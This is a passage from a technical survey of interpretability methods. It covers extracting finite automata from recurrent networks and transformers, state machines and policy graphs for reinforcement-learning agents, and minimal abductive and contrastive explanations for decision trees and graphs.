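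Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on brackets nested up to 11 deep. With each counterexample, L\* extended its automaton by one more level, and the final automata handled eight levels. These automata agreed with the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training words, but no finite automaton can handle brackets at every depth. When they looked for counterexamples by testing random words instead, the automata reached only two or three levels.

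### The Tomita experiments

Much of this research uses seven small languages that Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982. Their smallest DFAs have two to five states, so researchers can easily check whether an extracted automaton is right. The last column of the table comes from *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). It shows how many symbols must change on average to turn an accepted word of 14 symbols into a rejected one or the reverse.

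| Language | Accepted words | States | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 | 4.00 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 | 1.30 |
| 4 | no 000 | 4 | 1.22 |
| 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 | 1.00 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any of these may be missing) | 5 | 1.75 |

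The number of states doesn't reliably indicate how difficult a language is for a network. Language 6 has only three states, but changing a single symbol can change whether a string is accepted, so the network has to take every symbol into account.

In their earlier study, Wang and colleagues used second-order networks, which multiply each hidden value by each input value and so resemble the transition table of a DFA. They clustered the hidden vectors with k-means, kept the most frequent transitions and minimised the result. For each language, they trained 10 networks from random initial vectors and tried 13 values of k, from 3 to 15. On average, 75 per cent of the 130 extractions per language produced a DFA that classified the test words perfectly. The rate was 100 per cent for language 1 and 50 per cent for language 3, where many failures came from values of k that were too small. With enough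 clusters, the random initial vectors made little difference, which is evidence against Kolen's concern, at least for networks and words of this size.

The comparative study gave five types of network about the same number of weights and trained them all until they made no mistakes on the training words. With enough clusters, every type yielded accurate DFAs for the easier languages. For languages 5 and 6, second-order networks gave correct DFAs, while LSTMs, GRUs and simple recurrent networks did not. (A fifth type, which approximates the second-order multiplication, came second overall, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether it succeeded on language 5.)

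Wang and colleagues suggest that LSTMs and GRUs may have learned the hard languages, but that their states may not form compact groups in space, so k-means cannot find them. Weiss and colleagues' results support this, since their method extracted the correct DFA for all seven languages from GRUs in less than two seconds each. Those GRUs were larger and trained on different data, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a failed extraction may be due to the extraction method rather than the network.

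In some cases, the extracted DFA was more accurate than its network. Wang and colleagues trained a network on words of up to 15 symbols from language 4. After 40 rounds of training, it classified all the short test words correctly, but fewer than 1 per cent of words with 200 symbols. Nearly all random words of that length contain 000 and should be rejected, so the network must have been accepting almost all of them. The DFA extracted from it classified all the long words correctly. Its fidelity to the network on these words was therefore below 1 per cent, even though it was a perfect model of the language.

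Even some incorrect DFAs classified longer words more accurately than the networks they came from. Wang and colleagues extracted DFAs from two small networks that had perfect scores on short words, and the DFAs were 93 and 98 per cent accurate on those words. As the words grew longer, the networks made more mistakes while the DFAs made fewer, partly because longer words are more likely to break the rule, so a DFA that rejects most of them will usually be right.

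### From recurrent networks to transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which process all the symbols of a text together and use attention to combine information from different positions. They do not pass a single hidden vector from one symbol to the next, so what would count as a state is less obvious.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, avoid the problem by training a recurrent network to imitate the transformer's answers and its final internal vector. They then apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, consider this intermediate network unnecessary. They run the transformer on a word and treat the vector just before its output as the state the word leads to. They also extend L\* to Moore machines,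 because researchers often train transformers to give an output after every symbol.

Zhang and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a transformer often used to classify text, on 16 regular languages. It learned 11 of them well, and on these the extracted DFAs had a fidelity of at least 95 per cent. On eight of the 11 they agreed with the transformer on every test word. Here are some of the other results:

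| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Fidelity of the recurrent network | Fidelity of the DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Tomita 5 | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Parity (odd or even number of 1s) | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The last row is strange because the DFA almost always agreed with the transformer, while the recurrent network from which the program extracted the DFA agreed with the transformer only half the time. Perhaps the transformer gave nearly the same answer to every word, which a trivial DFA could reproduce. Whatever the reason, the fidelity of 99.6 per cent is not evidence that the extraction worked as intended.

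For languages that the transformer had not mastered, some extracted automata had about 30 states, although fewer than 10 would be enough. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers memorise sequences instead of learning the rule. They may be right, but L\* produces large automata for any network with irregular behaviour, including the recurrent networks of Weiss and colleagues, so an automaton's size alone doesn't show that the network memorised sequences.

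Adriaensen and Maene trained small one-layer transformers on words of 32 symbols and tested them on words of 100. For five of seven languages, they recovered the correct machine from all three transformers. For parity, the more important of the two exceptions, their program returned the correct machine in two of three cases, the same two-state machine that tracks even and odd in the examples above. But the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and over the last ten positions of the test words they were right only 46 per cent of the time. The extracted machines agreed with them there about half the time, no better than chance. The search had tried only short words, on which the transformer was right, so it found no disagreement and stopped.

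A surrogate with high fidelity can also reveal that a network was badly trained. Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on accepted words. For the language of words with only 1s, the extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly on the test words, but both were wrong at every position that counted because the machines had no rejecting state. One would expect this from a learner that has never seen a rejected word, and the mistake is obvious in the drawing.

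### What the work of 2025 and 2026 adds

Recent theory helps explain why a transformer may behave like a DFA only up to a certain length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that for any DFA and any number r, some transformer with r + 2 layers gives the DFA's answer on every word of up to 2^r − 1 symbols. For the two-state parity automaton and words of up to 1,023 symbols, the construction needs 12 layers and 26 numbers per position. The proof uses a simplified form of attention and gives no guarantee for longer words. It also constructs the weights directly, and training may not find them.

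Trained transformers have separate groups of vectors for separate states in some languages but not in others. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes transformers trained to predict the next symbol in three languages with known DFAs. For two of the languages, the predictions were always valid, and a simple classifier could identify the DFA's current state from the transformer's internal vectors. For the third, at most 98.3 per cent of the predictions were valid, and the vectors for different states overlapped.

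The DFA for the third language is not partially ordered. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) calls a DFA partially ordered if its states can be ordered so that no edge leads backwards, which means a run can never return to a state it has left. The parity automaton is not partially ordered either, since every 1 switches it between its two states. But this condition does not strictly separate the languages transformers learn from those they don't, because the transformers of Adriaensen and Maene did learn the language of 01 repeated any number of times, whose DFA also returns to earlier states.

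Larger automata are harder still. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained transformers on traces from very large DFAs that represent board games and city maps. The transformers did not reconstruct the underlying DFAs. An extraction method cannot recover an automaton that the network has not learned. At best, it can find a different automaton that describes what the network does.

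A more basic obstacle to extraction from a full-size language model is the size of its alphabet. The model reads tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. With 50,000 tokens, L\* would need 500,000 queries to fill one column of its table for a ten-state automaton, and there are 2.5 billion two-token sequences. The transformers in the extraction experiments above read alphabets of only a few symbols. One option is to group a model's outputs into a few dozen categories, as Cho and colleagues did with the traces of language-model agents, but the automaton then describes the agent's recorded behaviour and gives little information about the network inside it.

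### Explanatory graphs of image networks

Networks that classify images do not process symbols in order, so a graph extracted from one needs a different kind of node. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (Quanshi Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known example. A convolutional neural network (CNN) consists of layers of filters. Each filter slides over the image and responds strongly wherever a certain pattern appears, producing a map of where the filter was active.

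A single filter in a neural network may respond to more than one part of an object, such as the head and the tail of a horse. Each node in an explanatory graph therefore stands for one part pattern within a filter, so this filter would get separate nodes for the head and the tail. The graph has one level for each of several layers of the network. An edge connects two patterns in neighbouring layers if they tend to be active together and keep a stable position relative to each other.

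The method separates the patterns by their positions, without part labels. It works from the highest layer down. Suppose a filter responds at two places in pictures of horses. If one response regularly appears just above a neck pattern already found in a higher layer, and the other regularly appears behind a back pattern, the algorithm assigns them to different nodes. Within each layer, it alternates between assigning responses to nodes and adjusting the nodes' expected positions and connections to fit the responses better. It treats responses that fit no stable arrangement as noise.

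Zhang's team tested the nodes on pictures of animals in which people had marked landmarks such as the head. If a node always picks out the same part, its distance from a landmark should vary little from one picture to the next. This distance varied less for the nodes than for the strongest responses of the original filters. In another test, people marked a part in a few images, and the program combined suitable nodes to find that part in new images. The graph located the parts more accurately than the competing methods, as measured by the distance between the predicted and true positions relative to the size of the image.

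These tests are good evidence that the nodes correspond to parts of animals, but not that the network uses those parts to recognise the animal. A node for the head might find heads very reliably even if the network decides mainly by the grass in the background. To find out, one would have to cover the head in the image or suppress the node's responses, and see whether the network's answer changes. The graph is best understood as a catalogue of what the filters respond to. It can't be run as a classifier, so it has no fidelity in the sense used for automata.

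### Replacing the network or explaining it

For long words from language 4, the DFA of Wang and colleagues is a good replacement for its network but a bad explanation of it. A DFA that replaces its network should be judged by its accuracy, which can be tested directly on labelled data, and not by its fidelity to the network. It should also be compared with automata learned from the same labels without a network. Omlin and Giles, who concede that recurrent networks may not be the best tools for learning regular languages, did not compare their extracted automata with ones learned by state merging. A network does have the advantage that it can label words missing from the data, so L\* can query any word. But these labels can be wrong, and in the email example L\* would learn from them that "25.net" is a valid address.

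If the network stays in use, any conclusion about it drawn from the DFA depends on the DFA's fidelity. Suppose someone extracts an automaton for email addresses from a network that wrongly accepts "25.net". A model checker could prove that the automaton never accepts a word without an @ sign, but the network would still accept "25.net". The guarantees that make automata attractive as classifiers apply only to the automaton, not to the network it came from.

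A fidelity score also applies only to the kind of inputs used to measure it. If a DFA and a network agree on 1,000 random words, we can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on less than about 0.3 per cent of such words. This bound does not cover longer words or words chosen to cause errors. The parity transformers looked perfect on short words but failed on long ones, and the email network passed 2,000 test words before a targeted search found its mistakes in seconds. A useful fidelity test should therefore include words much longer than the training words and report the result for each length separately.

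Users don't always want higher fidelity, either. Zhou pointed out in 2004 that when extracted rules are more accurate than the network, making them more faithful makes them less accurate. For language 4, a more faithful DFA would have to accept long words that contain 000. This would be a defect to someone who wants a good classifier, but the most important finding to someone investigating the network. Hou and Zhou cite this dilemma but believe it did not affect their own task, because their automata lose information and so cannot be more accurate than their networks.

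Before using an extracted automaton to explain a network's decision on an input, one can at least check that both models give the same output for it, since the explanation does not apply if they disagree. Even when they agree, they may do so for different reasons. For example, the automaton may reject a word because it contains 000, while the network rejects it because of an accidental pattern in its training data. To test for this, one can change the word to remove the automaton's reason, such as by replacing the middle 0 with a 1, and check whether the network's output also changes.

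## State machines and state graphs for an agent's behaviour

An agent is a system, such as a robot or a program that plays a video game, that acts repeatedly in an environment. Its policy is the rule for choosing each action. Many agents learn their policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the policy to earn more reward. If a single observation does not contain all the information the agent needs, the policy must have a memory, which researchers often provide with a recurrent network.

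A state machine can replace the network, so that its current state and the latest observation determine what the agent does. A graph can instead summarise how another policy behaves, as the automata of Cho and colleagues do for language-model agents.

### From a recurrent policy to a Moore machine

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted recurrent policies for Atari video games into Moore machines. At each step, their network computes a list of features from the screen, updates its hidden vector with them and chooses an action from the hidden vector. The conversion has five steps:

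1. Run the trained network and record its features and hidden vectors.
2. Train two autoencoders, one for the features and one for the hidden vectors. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here every entry of the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert both autoencoders into the policy, so that everything the agent observes or remembers passes through a code. If the agent now plays worse, train the combined network to reproduce the original network's action probabilities.
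4. Run the combined network and fill in a table with a row for each memory code, a column for each observation code and the next memory code in each cell.
5. Minimise the table by merging memory codes that lead to the same behaviour and observation codes that always have the same effect.

The automata extracted from recurrent classifiers are separate from the network. In this method, the discrete memory is part of the new policy, so the table describes the agent that plays, at least for the situations that occurred in step 4.

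Koul and colleagues recovered the smallest machine in 11 of 12 settings on artificial tasks where they already knew what it was. The smallest machines for the Atari games were not known. The table shows the best-scoring machine for each game, or the smallest of them if several tied.

| Game | Original network's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Observation symbols after |
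|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The autoencoders reproduced this rare moment badly, so the new agent never presses the button and the game times out. Their average error could still be small, because nearly all the recorded steps come from ordinary play.

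Some of the machines look very easy to read. The Freeway agent always goes up. The Bowling agent ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of actions, then keeps repeating the last part. In the Pong machine, each symbol leads to the same state whatever the current state is, so the policy seems to be ten rules of the form "on this symbol, take this action".

But a reader can't apply the ten rules without knowing what the symbols mean. The network computes each symbol from a 6,400-pixel image. Judging by the published layer sizes, it uses about 15,000 weights to extract the features and about 800,000 more to encode them. Minimising then merges 372 codes into the ten symbols. A person could follow the machine by hand if someone else supplied the symbols, but most of the computation in playing Pong goes into finding the symbol. Koul and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet worked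 out what the symbols or states meant for any of the games.

### How a minimal machine misleads

Two of the three researchers later returned to these machines with new co-authors and found the minimal versions very hard to interpret. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) explains that minimising preserves the machine's actions but does not take into account what its states mean. In a minimal machine for Boxing, the frames at a single state include one in which the agent hits its opponent, one in which the opponent hits the agent and two in which the boxers stand apart, so a name based on the first frame would not describe the others.

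Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the large machine and simplify only how it is drawn. They replace each chain of states without branches by one arrow marked with its length, unroll loops that the agent goes through only once, and combine parallel edges. They also collapse the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation, and a Bowling machine with 630 states has only five of them.

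To find out what matters at a decision point, they take two frames that lead to different branches and calculate how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the frames' codes. The drawing for Pong has one decision point, from which three loops start. The important pixels are those around the ball and the tips of the paddles. The two frames are almost identical, and the agent's choice of loop depends on a very slight difference in where the game places the ball at the start of even and odd rounds. Someone looking only at the important pixels would naturally mistake this for aiming according to where the ball is.

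The researchers then tested whether the choice was useful. They removed branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the agent down the most used branch instead. If the score held up, they made the removal permanent. In Pong only one branch was left, and the agent still got the maximum score of 21. The same happened in all seven Atari games they studied. One machine for Space Invaders had 102 decision points, and its score stayed at 1,820 without any of them. Each of these agents could have played just as well without observing the game, by pressing a fixed sequence of buttons. Policies from a second learning algorithm gave the same result.

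This is possible because the games were deterministic, so the same actions always had the same results. The large machines are close to recordings of single games. One for Boxing has 1,274 states, 1,270 observation symbols and no decision points.

It also casts doubt on the earlier reading of Pong. The minimal machine suggested that the agent needs no memory, while the pruned machine shows that it needs no observations. Both can be true, because in a game that always unfolds the same way, the screen and the elapsed time can each be inferred from the other. We can't tell from either machine which of the two the original network relied on. The pruning test shows only that the branches were unnecessary. Danesh and colleagues compare the agent to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes according to whether the temperature is an even number.

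The method gave more satisfying results on two control tasks with random variation and named inputs. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The pruned machine has two decision points and scores 500, the same as the original. At one, the agent pushes left until the pole's velocity becomes positive, then switches to the other and pushes right. Anyone who knows some physics can check that this makes sense. The machine for Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm, is about as simple.

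The spacecraft-landing task was too hard for this method. In one version, pruning reduced the decision points only from 195 to 184. Minimising gave 41 states but lowered the average score from 180 to 165, probably because the table had no entries for situations that didn't occur in the recorded runs. In Atari games with added randomness, different runs shared so few states that the drawings were of little help. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the method may be inadequate there, or that the networks actually store many separate action sequences and follow whichever fits best.

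### Small memories from the start

An alternative is to give the policy a few discrete memory states before training begins. Koul and colleagues could not get this to work on Atari, but Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023) did so on two small puzzles in *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can open a door or take a small penalty to listen, and what it hears is wrong 15 per cent of the time. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −1, and opening the other door gives 0.1.

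The researchers gave the agent ten memory states and drew a graph whose nodes are pairs of an observation and a memory state. The graph shows that the agent waits until it has heard the tiger on the same side at least twice in a row, and then opens the other door. Waiting for a second matching sound is sensible. After one sound, the tiger is on that side with a probability of 85 per cent, and opening the other door would lose 0.065 on average. After two matching sounds, the probability is 97 per cent and the average gain is 0.067.

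In the other puzzle, the agent has to read a sign at its starting point and then walk left or right. The graph shows that it wastes one step at the start if the goal is on the right. Nishimori and colleagues concede that a small set of discrete memory states suits only relatively simple tasks.

### A state machine for robot arms

The robot controller by Pan and colleagues combines an automaton with neural networks. The automaton is a Mealy machine, so its output, unlike a Moore machine's, also depends on the latest input symbol. An image network turns the camera picture and the arm's position into a list of features, and a clustering algorithm groups these lists into symbols. The adapted version of L\* then builds the states and edges from recorded demonstrations.

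Each edge stores the average of the movements that the demonstrators made there. When the robot takes that edge, another network uses the current features to correct the average movement. The automaton tracks the phase of the task, such as "grasp" or "align", and provides a rough movement, while the networks recognise the situation and make the movement precise.

The table compares success rates with those of the best competing method on each task. The last three tasks used a real robot, and the only competing method on those tasks was π0.5, a large general-purpose robot model that the researchers had fine-tuned.

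| Task | Automaton and networks | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stack two cubes (simulated) | 76.0% | 73.6% |
| Insert a peg into a hole (simulated) | 63.2% | 53.1% |
| Five steps in a fixed order (simulated) | 96.8% | 90.6% |
| Five steps that build on each other (simulated) | 28.2% | 21.9% |
| Stack a Lego brick (real) | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Sort cans into bowls (real) | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| Move a clothes hanger (real) | 94.1% | 64.7% |

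The controller also has only 23 million parameters, against 3.4 billion for π0.5. The real-robot percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, so there were probably 17 attempts per task. On the cans, that would mean 16 successes against 13, a difference that could easily be chance, although the automaton did better on all three tasks. The Lego figures include half a point for each brick that rested on the other without locking into place.

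A reader can see some of the robot's behaviour in the diagram without knowing anything about the networks. In the Lego task, for example, the state "align" has a loop that lets the robot recover. If the camera picture does not yet match the symbol for "insert", the robot stays in "align" and tries again.

The diagram is less informative about how the controller chooses between states. In a version of the Lego task with two starting positions for the brick, two states can follow "grasp". The controller moves the arm, checks which symbol comes next, and selects the state that has an edge for that symbol. The symbol depends on where the arm went, which in turn depends on the correction network, so the diagram shows both possible next states but not why the controller selects one of them.

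It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the automaton, because the experiments do not include a robot that makes only the rough movements. In the peg task, the automaton from the most successful policy proposed movements relatively far from the demonstrated ones. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that it had not overfitted, but it also means that the network had more to correct. Different image networks led to different automata for the same task. Names such as "hold" came from a language model that was shown typical pictures from each cluster, so their accuracy depends on that model too.

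### Grouping an agent's states

A summary graph describes a policy without changing it. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced Abstracted Policy Graphs, in which each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike. The algorithm requires a policy without randomness, a record of transitions and a value function, which estimates the total reward the agent will earn from a given state.

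The algorithm first groups states by the action that the policy takes in them. Within each group, it then rates every yes/no feature by

(average value if no − average value if yes) × √(share with no × share with yes)

and ignores the sign. Suppose half the states in a group have a certain feature, and the average values are −2 with it and −5 without it. The rating is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If this is above the chosen threshold, say 1, the algorithm splits the group by that feature, and it continues until no rating exceeds the threshold. The probability on an edge from one group to another is the share of the first group's recorded transitions that lead to the second. The result is a Markov chain, a graph in which the probabilities for the next node depend only on the current one.

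Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented factory where making an item can use up other items. For example, if item 1 requires items 3 and 4, and item 3 requires item 4, the agent must make item 4, use it to make item 3, make item 4 again, and then make item 1. In the graph for a factory with eight items, one node stands for all states in which items 2 and 3 are present, and its action is to make item 1. Items 2 and 3 are the parts that item 1 requires in that factory. The node covers up to 32 states, and the reader can ignore the other five items.

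With 15 items there are 32,768 states. Given transitions from only 10 per cent of the non-terminal states, the algorithm was right more than 93 per cent of the time about whether a feature matters in a given state. Given transitions from 80 per cent of them, it was right 98.7 per cent of the time. As the number of items rose from 5 to 30, and the number of states from 32 to more than a billion, the number of nodes in the graphs grew more slowly than the number of items.

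These conditions were favourable because every feature was a named yes/no fact and the values were exact, neither of which is true for a robot with a camera. Equal values also don't guarantee that the agent will act the same way later. Suppose that from two states the agent takes the same first action and reaches its goal in five steps, but by different routes. The values are equal, so the two states may share a node, and the graph may show a 50 per cent chance of each route even though the agent always takes the same route from each state.

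### Policy graphs and the questions they answer

Policy graphs, which Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah proposed in 2017, do not even require access to the policy. Someone watches the agent and describes each situation with predicates, which are statements such as "the agent is holding soup". Each combination of predicates is a node. Counting then gives two sets of probabilities, P(action | state) for what the agent does and P(next state | state, action) for how the world responds. Here are invented counts for a cooking robot, where "interact" means using whatever is in front of it:

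| State | Visits | Interact | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding soup, at the serving counter | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| Holding soup, elsewhere | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| No soup, at the serving counter | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| No soup, elsewhere | 300 | 90 | 210 |

To answer "When do you interact?", a program finds the states in which interacting is the most likely action and looks for a short description that fits only those states. The answer here is "when I am holding soup at the serving counter". For "What do you do when you are holding soup?", it adds up the first two rows and answers that the robot moves 69 per cent of the time. For "Why did you move just now?", it can look for the most similar state in which the robot usually does something else and name the difference. If the robot was holding soup elsewhere, the answer is "because I was not at the serving counter".

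The short answers can leave out a lot. The answer to the question about interacting covers only 38 of the 136 interactions in the table. Of the other 98, 90 are in the last row, where the robot may have been picking up onions. The graph can't show whether it was unless someone adds a predicate for being next to the onions.

### What an agent is trying to do

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, note that such answers mention only the current situation, while people usually explain actions by their goals. They therefore ask the user to propose desires, each made up of a set of states and an action, such as being at the serving counter with soup and handing it over. The agent's intention in a given state is the probability that it will fulfil the desire, summed over all paths through the graph.

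For example, suppose an agent carrying soup is away from the counter. It reaches the counter on 50 per cent of its steps, stays away on 40 per cent and loses the soup for good on 10 per cent. At the counter, it serves the soup 95 per cent of the time and otherwise walks away. Its intention to serve is then 99 per cent at the counter and 83 per cent elsewhere. The user also sets a commitment threshold, such as 50 per cent, and the program attributes an intention to the agent only in states where the intention is at or above that threshold.

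The experiments used Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and serve onion soup. In one state, an agent stands with a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. The program reports that the agent intends to serve soup, with a probability of 82 per cent. To explain how, it repeatedly picks the next state with the highest intention and produces the plan "interact, right, down, interact", which means taking the soup, walking to the counter and handing it over. The explanation of why the agent interacts is less natural, giving a 99 per cent probability of an expected increase of 0.01 in the intention.

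Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues proposed three desires: to serve soup, to start a new pot and to add onions to a pot already being prepared. They built each graph from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps. In a kitchen where the agents worked in separate areas, the program could attribute an intention to one agent 77 per cent of the time at a threshold of 50 per cent, and the average probability that the agent would fulfil it was 91 per cent. In a small shared kitchen, it could do so only 15 per cent of the time for agents that specialised in serving, because they appeared idle most of the time.

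The 91 per cent is the paper's measure of reliability, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because it is calculated from the graph's own probabilities, not by checking the program's predictions against new games. The figure also can't fall below the threshold, since it averages only over states that meet the threshold. Even an agent that acted at random had a high reliability, although the program attributed intentions to it less than 0.1 per cent of the time in the shared kitchen.

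A stricter test is to play the game by choosing actions according to the graph's probabilities. In the kitchen with separate areas, one agent and its partner scored 108 points on average. The score fell to zero when a graph with the basic predicates replaced the agent. Adding predicates for the partner's position restored the score. The basic graph had evidently left out something essential, yet the measures of intention were almost the same for both graphs.

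The method did expose one agent that had learned nothing useful. In a third kitchen, this agent never reached a state in which it could fulfil any of the three desires. Its partner did all the work, but their joint score of 102 points might have made the agent seem competent.

### Behaviour that the summary has never seen

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that the states that most need an explanation are often rare. A graph built from counts is least reliable for these states. In their example, an agent is rewarded for driving on green and penalised for driving on red, at a traffic light that is green only 5 per cent of the time. A graph that merges green with yellow can't represent the right policy. It still scores better than a graph that keeps green separate on a common measure, the average uncertainty about the next action, because the mistake affects so few steps that it hardly changes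 the average.

One of the Overcooked agents failed in a state that had no node in its graph. It stood next to the serving counter holding soup, with an onion on the counter in front of it. Instead of serving the soup, it kept alternating between trying to interact with the onion and turning around. None of the 1,500 recorded games contained this state, so the graph could not have revealed the problem beforehand. A sample of 1,500 games has a 22 per cent chance of missing a state that occurs on average once in every thousand.

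The researchers found the problem by plotting the agent's intentions over a new game and looking for stretches with none. Their plot also marks every step where the agent is in a state missing from the graph. Merging rare states into common ones would make the graph smaller but remove this warning.

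## Explaining a single decision of a graph or automaton

A policy graph built from counts can only estimate why an agent acted as it did. When the graph or automaton is itself the model, a program can explain a decision exactly. The obvious explanation is the path from the start to the output, which correctly describes what the model did but may include tests that made no difference to the output.

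A decision graph for "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" can test the features in that order. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the path goes through all four tests and ends at yes. But x₃ and x₄ are both 1, which guarantees a yes whatever the values of x₁ and x₂. A reader who takes the whole path as the reason will wrongly believe that x₁ and x₂ contributed.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found unnecessary tests in most of the decision trees they checked, including examples from textbooks. One tree, produced by software that learns optimal sparse trees for interpretability, has a path that tests five features, although two of them guarantee the result. In the published trees of this kind, 55 to 75 per cent of the paths contained unnecessary tests.

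A better learning algorithm can't always remove redundant tests from a tree's paths. Suppose the rule is "at least one of ten features is 1". A tree can output "no" only after checking all ten features, so one of its paths must check nine features that are 0 before testing the last. If the last feature is 1, the output is "yes", and that feature alone guarantees it, so the other nine tests are redundant.

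Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. But a person can still simulate a small tree with redundant paths, so it remains transparent in Lipton's sense. The result is a stronger objection to presenting a path as the reason for a decision than to calling trees interpretable.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

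Let κ be the function that the model computes, v the input and c = κ(v) the model's output. A set X of features guarantees the output if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

An abductive explanation is a set of features that guarantees the output, but would no longer do so if any feature were removed. It explains why the model produced that output.

A set Y of features can alter the output if

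there is an input x with xⱼ = vⱼ for all j outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the output. It explains why the model did not give a different output. In both definitions, "minimal" means that every feature in the set is needed, though another explanation of the same decision may have fewer features.

On the input 1, 1, 1, 1, the rule with two pairs has two abductive explanations, {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}. Changing the answer to no requires breaking both pairs, so the contrastive explanations are {x₁, x₃}, {x₁, x₄}, {x₂, x₃} and {x₂, x₄}. Each contrastive explanation contains one feature from each abductive explanation. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. Alexey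 Ignatiev and others proved this for classifiers in 2020, building on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty devices.

If we fix the features in X and free the others, the output can change exactly when the free features include a whole contrastive explanation. So X guarantees the output exactly when it contains at least one feature of every contrastive explanation. Likewise, if we free the features in Y and fix the others, the output can change exactly when the fixed features do not include a whole abductive explanation, which means that Y contains at least one feature of every abductive explanation.

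A decision can have far more explanations of one kind than of the other. With ten pairs and every value equal to 1, there are ten abductive explanations, one per pair, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contrastive ones.

The duality implies that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one. This helps detect bias. *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that accepts job applicants who are young and went to a top university, who went to a top university and have work experience, or who have work experience and are male. It rejects Ella, a young woman with work experience who did not go to a top university. The only abductive explanation is that she is not male and did not go to a top university. Each of these two features is also a contrastive explanation by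 itself, so the classifier would have accepted a man with the same record.

An explanation that leaves out a sensitive feature is not enough to rule that feature out, since another explanation of the same decision may contain it. For a decision tree, a program can determine in polynomial time whether any explanation contains the feature, because each leaf with a different class yields at most one contrastive explanation. For decision graphs in general, this problem is in NP, and Huang and Marques-Silva use a SAT solver for it.

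### Finding one explanation in a decision graph

For trees, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a simple test. A condition on the path is unnecessary if the remaining conditions still contradict every path to another class. Huang and colleagues extended the idea to decision graphs with what they call an explanation graph. It has the same nodes and edges as the decision graph but keeps only the information that matters for one input:

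1. Mark each terminal node 1 if it has the same class as the input, and 0 if it has a different class.
2. Mark each edge 1 if the input satisfies its condition, and 0 if not.
3. To test a set of free features, search from the root. At a node with a fixed feature, follow only the edge marked 1. At a node with a free feature, follow every edge.
4. If the search reaches a terminal node marked 0, the free features can alter the output. Otherwise, the fixed features guarantee it.

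To find an abductive explanation, the program starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing each feature, it searches the graph, and if it can reach a 0, it fixes that feature again. To find a contrastive explanation, it starts with every feature free and fixes them one at a time, undoing any step that makes the 0s unreachable. Each search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, and the program needs about one search per feature.

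On the input 1, 1, 1, 1 for the rule with two pairs, the program first frees x₁. The search can then reach x₃ as well as x₂, but every branch still ends at "yes". This remains true when the program also frees x₂. Freeing x₃ makes "no" reachable, so the program fixes x₃ again, and then x₄ for the same reason. The explanation is {x₃, x₄}, although the path for this input tests only x₁ and x₂ before ending at "yes". If the program goes through the features in reverse order, it finds {x₁, x₂} instead.

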